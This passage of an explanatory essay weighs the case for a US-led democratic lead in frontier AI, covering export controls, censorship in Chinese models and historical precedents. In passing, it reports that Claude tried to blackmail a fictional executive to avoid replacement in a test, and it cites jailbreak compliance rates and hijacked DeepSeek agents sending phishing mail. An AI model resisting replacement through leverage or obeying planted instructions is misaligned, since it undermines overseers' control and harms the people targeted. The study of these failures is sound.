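# Should the Most Advanced AI Be Built by the United States and Allied Democracies?

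## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The democratic-lead argument is that the United States and allied democracies should build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) first and stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. Its supporters include the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, members of both parties in Congress and many writers on national security. Three successive American administrations have acted on parts of it, mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Critics reply that such a policy can shut out foreigners, including allies, that racing is dangerous, and that a country far ahead of all others may abuse its position.

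### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models, and run them for customers, on very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" means those chips and the computing time they supply. Compute matters politically because governments can restrict it with export controls, which are legal rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or countries. These controls can work at a few points in the supply chain because American companies design the best AI chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that the most advanced factories need.

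A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse or withdraw access. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the company did this in September 2025, when it closed its model Claude to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Providers also write usage policies, which set rules on what customers may do. They give up most of this control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese developers have released many of their models this way.

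Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the political dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing what it counted as more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

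### The argument as Anthropic now states it

The most compact statement of the claim is on Anthropic's policy page. The company says that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for it, including "whether it is safe, whose security it protects, and whose interests it serves". (Norms are shared expectations about how a technology may be used, whether or not they are written into law.) Anthropic prefers that developers build this AI in democracies because a government that answers to its people faces checks on how it uses a powerful technology. The company argues that without such checks, AI could become a tool for surveillance and repression.

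Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026, gives a longer version of the claim. It first argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to watch, censor and arrest others, and that powerful AI might remove this limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and expects frontier models to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

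The paper's argument about military power is mostly about timing. A government can put a new capability in a model to use within weeks, so whoever has the model first has a real but short advantage. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human direction. If a Chinese developer had reached that level before an American one, China's government could have used the model first, against American infrastructure. The paper also makes an argument about safety. When developers are nearly level, they feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to impose rules that might slow their own side. Anthropic concludes that a wide lead would make caution easier and improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

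To show what is at stake, the paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and curbed smuggling and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI almost exclusively to a small group of autocracies. The American lead also helps sustain itself, because it attracts partners, who enlarge the market and the coalition that sets norms, and because it keeps drawing talented researchers to the United States.

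In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China's government brings them into its economy and armed forces faster than the democracies adopt their own better models. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because their prices are low. These data centres run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare for export because its companies meet demand at home with American chips. They buy the American chips under licence, smuggle them in or rent them in data centres abroad.

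Based on this comparison, Anthropic asks the government to close the gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, deter distillation, and promote the export of American AI. The target of a 12 to 24 month lead is ambitious, given that the paper's estimate of the lead in May 2026 was "at least several months".

The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and nearly everything in them depends on whether Washington tightens its controls. They don't include a case where Chinese developers keep up despite tighter controls, or one where an American government misuses a wide lead. The paper uses the term "democracies" throughout, but in the favourable scenario every frontier developer is American. Allied countries contribute chips and machinery, and are otherwise customers and coalition members.

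### Where the argument came from

Most of these ideas were in print two years earlier. On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the coming of AI that can match and then far exceed human experts. Trent Kannegieter (2024) soon objected that its forecasts rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner makes the political case in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, and his argument is chiefly about war. He recalls that in the Gulf War a coalition with military technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The analogy depends on how quickly research turns into working weapons, which he admits is uncertain.

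His second concern is that a dictatorship could become permanent. Past dictatorships ended, often because soldiers or citizens turned on the ruler, but an army and police force of obedient machines would never rebel. Aschenbrenner says he trusts free societies because they can experiment and correct their errors, not because they have the right values. He says he does not know what the right values are.

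He also supplied the argument's usual explanation of how a lead would serve safety. A two-month lead over China would leave the United States no time to spare, but with a two-year lead it could delay for, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure that it could control the new systems. Once American victory was clear, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer it a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

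Seven weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented a similar choice in the *Washington Post*. Either the United States and its allies would advance an AI that spread its benefits widely, or authoritarian states would use AI to strengthen their own power. "There is no third option", he wrote, in a passage that *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes at length. Altman asked for tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" to cover export controls and foreign investment, and new bodies to set global norms. He suggested the organisation that coordinates internet domain names as one model for these bodies. In an interview with Axios (2024) he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

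In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, taking the name from a then forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, as a stick, and would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI, as a carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support. The offer would somewhat resemble the "Atoms for Peace" programme, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped that the outcome might be an "eternal 1991",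 in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Amodei is more doubtful in the essay than this summary suggests. He sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance, which are both useful to autocrats. He therefore thinks democracies must work to secure a good outcome. He also treats the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country as a separate problem that an international lead would not settle. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejected the whole strategy as contrary to America's own security interests.

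In June 2025 the argument was put to a House committee, with a narrower request attached. In his testimony, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Jack Clark (2025) said that AI systems are "a reflection of the societies that build them". Anthropic's policy page describes governments shaping AI through rules and norms, whereas Clark said that a country's politics also enter the model itself. As evidence he offered Anthropic's tests of R1, a model by DeepSeek. When testers gave R1 the role of an online moderator, it treated content in ways that matched known Chinese censorship, and it also rated criticism of human rights abuses by Saudi Arabia, India and the United States more harshly. The updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

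These were a company's tests of a competitor, but the US government's own testing centre also reported a gap in the same direction. Anthropic cites the centre's finding that, under a common method of getting round safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The results are evidence about DeepSeek more than about authoritarian countries in general, and only the moderation test bears directly on politics. Clark held that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", and described an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He wanted federal testing of models as well as stronger chip controls.

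In December 2025, Chhabra told senators that the country that leads in AI would shape the global order of the century. The one point he wanted them to remember was that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up.

### Three versions, with different policies

People mean different things by an American or democratic lead. In 2024, Amodei meant the lead of a coalition that would seek to add members and eventually bargain with its adversaries. This version requires the United States to share benefits with partners, and it has had modest success so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review on his blog, Dubach found that the coordinated democratic coalition Aschenbrenner wanted had not appeared and that export controls had loosened. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*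 reported that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on trusted supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology. This cooperation on supplies is much more limited than a joint decision about how to use frontier models.

American primacy is the simpler position that the United States should be first because it is the United States. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", according to *Trump* (2026) in RedState, a partisan outlet that printed the remarks at length. Super Intelligence, or SI, has been his government's official term for AI since that speech, and it does not imply abilities beyond those of humans. In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" of control and promised to encourage the technology. Two weeks later he created a Super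 Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In November he again claimed that the winner of the race wins everything, according to El Watan's *ترامب* (2026), an Egyptian report. He does not address how the winner governs itself in these remarks. In this version, allies are largely a market. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims at "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", which means the chips, models and software together.

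A third version gives the leading role to particular companies. Chhabra said American frontier developers must "remain dominant" in the competition, and asked Congress to consider barring Chinese-owned companies from frontier models across the industry. But the companies disagree about what the government should do. In late July 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for broad access to AI to protect against control by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) placed Altman on both sides.

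People who agree that "America must lead" can still disagree about testing, alliances and open-weight models. Amodei would accept compulsory testing in the United States. Trump has backed a voluntary agreement with the companies, and told Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". The kind of coalition Amodei describes must offer its partners dependable benefits, which American primacy does not promise them. A supporter of primacy may want American developers to release more open-weight models to win foreign users, while a developer of hosted models has both safety and revenue reasons to be wary.

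### What the proponents gain

Most of the people quoted above would benefit if others accepted their argument. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and controls on chips and distillation would weaken those competitors. Chhabra proposed voluntary international standards for trusted AI and said that a natural outcome would be a stronger preference for American models in allied markets. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Altman's article suggests that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside his essay. A president can claim leadership in AI as a national success. Anthropic also timed its paper to coincide with Trump's visit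 to China and Congress's debate over export controls.

The sharpest accusation of self-interest came from Nathan Leamer, who also wants America to win and runs Build American AI, an advocacy group with its own interest in the debate. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, he argued that Anthropic was using a real threat from China to justify regulation that would entrench its own position. He has a fair point about emphasis, since a paper that ranks model intelligence above all other fronts of competition favours companies whose strength is model intelligence. He also faults Anthropic for offering no strategy to spread American technology abroad, which is less fair because exporting American AI is one of its three requests.

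A company can be right about a danger from which it profits, and Anthropic gave up some sales when it refused Chinese-owned customers. Still, these interests are a reason for more caution about figures that only one company can check, such as Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts, than about results that outsiders can reproduce.

### The four premises

Put in general terms, the democratic-lead argument needs four premises:

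1. Where developers build AI shapes its norms.
2. Democracies set better norms, because their governments answer to voters.
3. The United States and its allies can keep the lead.
4. The benefits of the lead exceed the costs of racing, exclusion and concentrated power.

Not every version of the claim needs all four premises. Someone who wants American primacy for its own sake doesn't need the one about voters. The military case barely depends on norms, since a hostile government with better tools for cyberattack is dangerous whatever the norms are. But the broader claim, that a democratic lead would be good for people outside the United States as well as inside it, fails if any of the four is false. The premise about norms also counts partly against that claim, because if the country of origin shapes AI, the faults of American politics will shape American models.

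Proponents argue for some of these premises more fully than others. They have written a great deal about keeping the lead and the harm a Chinese lead would do. Anthropic's 2028 paper discusses the danger of a close race at some length but has little on how a wide American lead might harm countries that don't share it, even though the company warns on its policy page that a few companies or countries could lock in advantages that leave others behind.

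## Does the first builder of a technology set its rules?

The first of the four premises is that the place where AI is built shapes its norms. A builder could shape them in five ways: what it trains a model to say and refuse, the usage policy it writes, whom it gives access, the technical standards it establishes, and the example it or its government sets by using the technology first. Researchers have measured the training of models directly. Older evidence on access, standards and first use comes from internet naming, commercial encryption and armed drones, where the United States was also early.

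### What models say and refuse

China's government tells developers what their models may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or incites separatism. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The internet regulator counted 238 services that did so in 2024. It also audits models, with particular attention to political questions.

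Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

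Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than government rules. The language of the question affected refusals, but less than whether the model came from China, and it should have mattered most if the models had merely absorbed censored Chinese text. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, though Chinese models should have refused harmless questions too if they were just weaker or more timid. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, also predated the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals, and they note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain why it refused less.

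Counting refusals understates the effect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but its final answers often omitted material that appeared in its visible reasoning. Newer models seem to have moved further in this direction. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested current models for the evaluation company Vals AI and found that most of the Chinese ones rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. They don't do so consistently, though. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and listed the evidence.

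The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test used 190 open questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The absolute rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

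In late 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Foreign users who don't write in Chinese therefore see much less of the censorship.

CAISI has a stake in the result. Its instructions come from a plan to secure American leadership, and the commerce secretary introduced the DeepSeek report by declaring that "American AI dominates". But others find a gap in the same direction. The German company Aleph Alpha, which also develops models, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the benchmark, says that the Chinese models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41%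 of cases.

The results on harmful requests are harder to connect to politics. Besides the jailbreak result that Anthropic cites, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when British and American government testers asked a newer Moonshot model to develop exploits and attack a simulated network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so this result can't be used to compare how often the models refuse.

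Chinese developers may train carefully for the rules their government enforces and neglect the rest. But when CAISI tested the American models in 2025, no federal law required their refusals either. The companies made those decisions, and a less cautious American company could have decided otherwise.

### The developer, the country and the language

A broader study compares many countries and avoids asking models for their opinions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the languages each model supports, up to six. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the writer viewed the person. They also tagged each person with the causes they stood for, such as human rights or nationalisation,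 and averaged the ratings by tag. The method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, though it relies on the models to grade their own text.

The models' region of origin made a clear difference. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to those associated with Russia and the Soviet Union. In their 2024 preprint, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues reported that American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

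Models from the same country also differed considerably. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's. The researchers infer that Baidu aims its model at the Chinese market and that Alibaba focuses more on users abroad, possibly because it wants to beat Western models on international leaderboards. So part of what looks like a national trait comes from the company or its target market. The study did not try to identify causes, and it is hard to separate the effect of a model's country from the effects of its training data and main language.

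Governments can also influence models that they neither build nor regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to show that state control of the media already affects models through their training data. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, because state-run sources supply a large share of Chinese text online, while Beijing's English propaganda is a small part of a much larger pool. The models tested included two Claude models and two from OpenAI, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI*. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Messing later found that newer models complete state-media phrases from memory at higher rates. Ozerov found that most current models also give more favourable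 answers in Chinese, and that the difference is much larger in Chinese-made models.

American caution can have a similar result. The Gold Report describes a study by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. One reason is a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where such criticism can lead to prison. Anthropic replied that its newer models make fewer unnecessary refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political material that showed almost no malicious intent.

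Researchers disagree about when the bias enters. Waight and colleagues point to the text that models learn from. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, traces it to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and says the language of the question amplifies it. Both accounts can be true, each for different biases. If post-training matters more, the builder has more control, and so does anyone who can repeat that stage.

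### Can users train the bias out?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a small set of chosen examples. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, used modest amounts of text to fine-tune models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. But Ozerov found that while some fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen lean less towards China, the original model's positions can still reappear.

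Distillation offers another way, and the results conflict. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about something else. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, cautions that CTGT studied one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says the ones it ships don't use Chinese models.

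Research by Naseh and colleagues in 2025 suggested otherwise. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. DeepSeek had built several of those models on Qwen, another Chinese model, so some of the censorship may have come from Qwen.

On present evidence, a skilled buyer with a reason to look for political slant can remove much of it but should not assume that it is all gone. Many buyers will not look for it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy, often in places hard to track, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour. Albergotti points out that the techniques for removing slant also remove other guardrails. An American developer that releases a model's weights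 therefore cannot count on the model's refusals surviving either.

### Usage policies and control of access

A usage policy can reach further than a national law, because it applies to a hosted model's customers in every country and the provider can close their accounts. But the provider can also rewrite the policy. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. The provider of an open-weight model has little power to enforce its policy. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work.

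Controlling access is stronger than a written policy because it doesn't depend on the customer's good faith. In 2025, without any new law, Anthropic changed what firms in third countries could use by cutting off companies that were majority Chinese-owned. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did in 2026 with an order on foreign access. But exclusion sets a norm only if those excluded have no way around it. They may open accounts under false names, as Anthropic says Chinese developers did, or switch to a competitor with looser rules.

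In the early 1990s, American companies led the market for commercial software, and the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption by classing it as a munition that needed a licence. In practice, companies could easily export software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

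Meanwhile, the mathematics behind encryption was public. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad soon after he published it in 1991, and foreign companies were selling encryption products that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales for no gain in security, and in January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most of the export limits on retail products.

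The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary foreign browsers for several years. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had required for exports, which attackers could exploit. But the US government never got the rule it wanted, that governments should be able to read encrypted messages when necessary. Open-weight models resemble encryption software in that copies spread freely, though they need much more computing power to run. Hosted models are different because foreigners can use them for years without having a copy.

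### Standards and the example of ICANN

A technical standard can outlast its creator's lead if many others build on it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside data and software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. But a message format doesn't restrict who uses it, so a secret police force could adopt it as well as a hospital. Where a standard involves political choices, other countries can contest it in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where each national member has one vote regardless of how many frontier models its companies have built.

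The internet's naming system is the best example of a builder's lasting influence. American researchers on government contracts created the system, which turns a name such as example.com into a computer's numerical address. In 1998 the Commerce Department arranged for a Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to manage it, but kept the right to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. Many governments, including China's and Brazil's, argued for international control at UN summits in 2003 and 2005 but failed to win it.

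They failed largely because a separate naming system would have cut its users off from everyone else. The US government gave up its role in October 2016, under pressure after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, but it had already ruled out any replacement run by governments. The arrangement has held since. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's domains, and ICANN refused because it considered itself bound to be neutral.

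Altman proposed ICANN as a model for AI, but ICANN coordinates internet names and has no authority over what people may publish or read. China joined the common naming system and built the world's most extensive internet censorship on top of it. ICANN's founders also had an advantage that AI developers lack, since internet users need a shared directory of names but can use different language models.

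### First use and the drone precedent

When the first government to use a technology justifies doing so, others can repeat its argument. In November 2002 an American Predator drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, far from any declared battlefield. Over the next decade the United States carried out hundreds of such strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and justified them as self-defence against terrorists whom local governments could not or would not stop. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in 2010 that other states would claim the same right. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, acknowledged in 2012 that the United States was setting precedents for countries that might care less about civilian lives.

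Other countries followed the American example. In August 2015 Britain killed one of its own citizens, Reyaad Khan, with a drone in Syria, where Parliament had not authorised military action, citing self-defence. Pakistan and Nigeria began to use armed drones at about the same time. The United States tried to encourage restraint by refusing most requests to buy its armed drones, but China sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2016 the United States persuaded dozens of governments to sign a non-binding declaration on the responsible export and use of armed drones, but China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

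States that wanted to kill enemies abroad would probably have done so without the American example, as some had before. Still, a democracy was the first to use this technology on a large scale, and the permissive norm in its conduct spread much further than the restrictive norms in its speeches and export rules. This is a problem for the democratic-lead argument, which tends to assume that the leader will follow the rules it recommends.

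Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners was a small test of the more hopeful possibility, since it might have become a norm of cautious release. Three months later, in July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and scheduled the release of its weights for eleven days after the launch. Kimi K3 scored well below the best American models in the British and American tests, so it was not the equal of Mythos. But it completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network in one of ten attempts, and there is no sign that Anthropic's example restrained Moonshot.

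### When the market sets the rule

Sometimes the rules for a technology come from a place that builds very little of it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described one version of this, the "Brussels effect", in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. The European Union regulates its own market, and foreign companies then apply its rules worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more. Bradford gives five conditions: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a willingness to make them strict, a target that cannot easily move elsewhere (such as consumers rather than capital), and a product or business that is expensive to divide between markets. For example, Apple moved its new iPhones to the USB-C port in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, both in Europe and elsewhere.

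Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has likewise placed duties on providers of general-purpose models who serve the European market, wherever they are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that details these duties, while Meta refused.

Bradford's last condition is the one that may not hold for AI, because a provider can change a model's behaviour or availability by country. In 2024, Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from users in the EU. Ozerov's tests suggest that a model's politics can also vary by market. When he told Chinese models that a US company was using them, their answers generally became less favourable to China. A large market can therefore protect its own citizens even if its rules don't spread, so allied democracies can have some influence without building frontier models.

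### Invention or adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more economic power by spreading technologies with many uses, such as machine tools and computers, through the whole economy than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses put computers to wider use.

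Ding writes about economic power, but his argument plausibly extends to norms, because people form habits and expectations around the tools they use. If it does, a cheap model a few months behind the frontier could influence more of the world than the best model does. The House committee fears something like this. It attributes the popularity of Chinese open-weight models to low cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier, says that American companies offer no competitive open-weight alternative, and describes the free releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% in 2025.

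Defenders of the first premise can reply that frontier AI differs from machine tools in two ways. A factory owned the lathe it bought, but users of a hosted model keep depending on its provider, so wide adoption extends the builder's control. AI may also help build better AI, in which case the leader would reach each new level first and followers would never have a stable technology to adopt.

The reply about hosting is sound for customers who need the best model and have no alternative. But many don't need it, and wanting to avoid dependence is a reason to choose open weights. The reply about compounding is more speculative. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and says this is roughly the usual gap between the American and Chinese frontiers. If the House committee is right that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted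 from American models, a leader's gains also help its pursuers.

### When being first matters

The first builder of a technology has power over its norms when it keeps control of the product after people start using it, and when users who refuse its terms have no good substitute. Hosted frontier models meet both conditions for now, but the power over any given capability lasts only until someone offers that capability in an open-weight model. At the gap CAISI measured, that would be less than a year. To keep its influence longer, a builder has to use that time to establish something that others would find hard to leave, as the United States did with domain names.

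The first builder's influence also depends on its own restraint, since other governments may copy its actions instead of following its advice. It will have less say in large markets where governments set their own conditions for sale.

The findings about censorship suggest that a model reflects the rules of the country where it was built, whether or not that country was first. Chinese models reflect Chinese rules even though their developers are behind, and they would still do so if the American lead grew to two years. A longer lead would reduce their influence only if it led people to use other models, which depends on price and on whether foreigners can get reliable access to American ones.

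## Does the seller's political system decide how AI is used abroad?

Governments have bought AI surveillance systems from both China and the democracies for more than a decade. Their purchases can be used to test part of the second premise, that democracies set better norms. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic claims that China's exports have helped autocrats in other countries "to more effectively stifle dissent". If that is right and sellers in democracies have done better, where AI comes from matters a great deal to people in third countries.

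Researchers have found that autocracies and weak democracies buy AI disproportionately from China. But researchers have not shown that these governments repress less when they buy from a democracy, and companies in the United States, Europe and Israel have also supplied abusive governments.

### From camera to arrest

An AI surveillance system works in five steps. First, it collects records from cameras, phone companies, hotels, banks and websites. In *US tech companies enabled the surveillance and detention of hundreds of thousands*, the Associated Press (AP) describes the Yangs, a family in rural China whose train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls all go to the government. The second step, identification, attaches a name to each record. Facial recognition software, for example, turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest match among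 the photographs in an identity database. Linking software then gathers each person's records and connects that person with relatives and contacts. In the fourth step, flagging, fixed rules or a statistical model pick out people for attention. Finally, an officer acts on the flag, for instance by questioning or detaining the person.

Language models add little to the first two steps, since somebody still has to install the cameras and older software already matches faces. They help most with linking and flagging, because much of what a police force collects is speech and text, such as phone calls, chat messages and informers' reports. Older software could search this material for keywords, but a person had to read or listen to it to tell a joke from a threat. A language model can translate it, summarise it and sort it by the speaker's attitude. An hour of conversation is roughly 9,000 words,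 and in 2025 a small model could read a transcript of that length for less than one US cent. Language models also let officers with no technical training search a database in ordinary language. The models make mistakes, but these matter less to a government that doesn't have to justify an arrest in court.

### Xinjiang

Chinese police have put the five steps together most completely in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that connected officers to the platform. The app directed officers to investigate people for mostly legal behaviour, such as using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones.

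In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked official bulletin. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the detention camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing defends its surveillance as counterterrorism, according to Phayul's *US tech giants enabled China’s surveillance of Tibetans and Uyghurs*.

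Anthropic cites Xinjiang when it argues that AI could free governments from their dependence on human enforcers. But Xinjiang, the best-documented case so far, involved a great many enforcers. By one count, the authorities there advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year from mid-2016, and the growing police force used software to identify people to pick up. Such software may still replace enforcers later.

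### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

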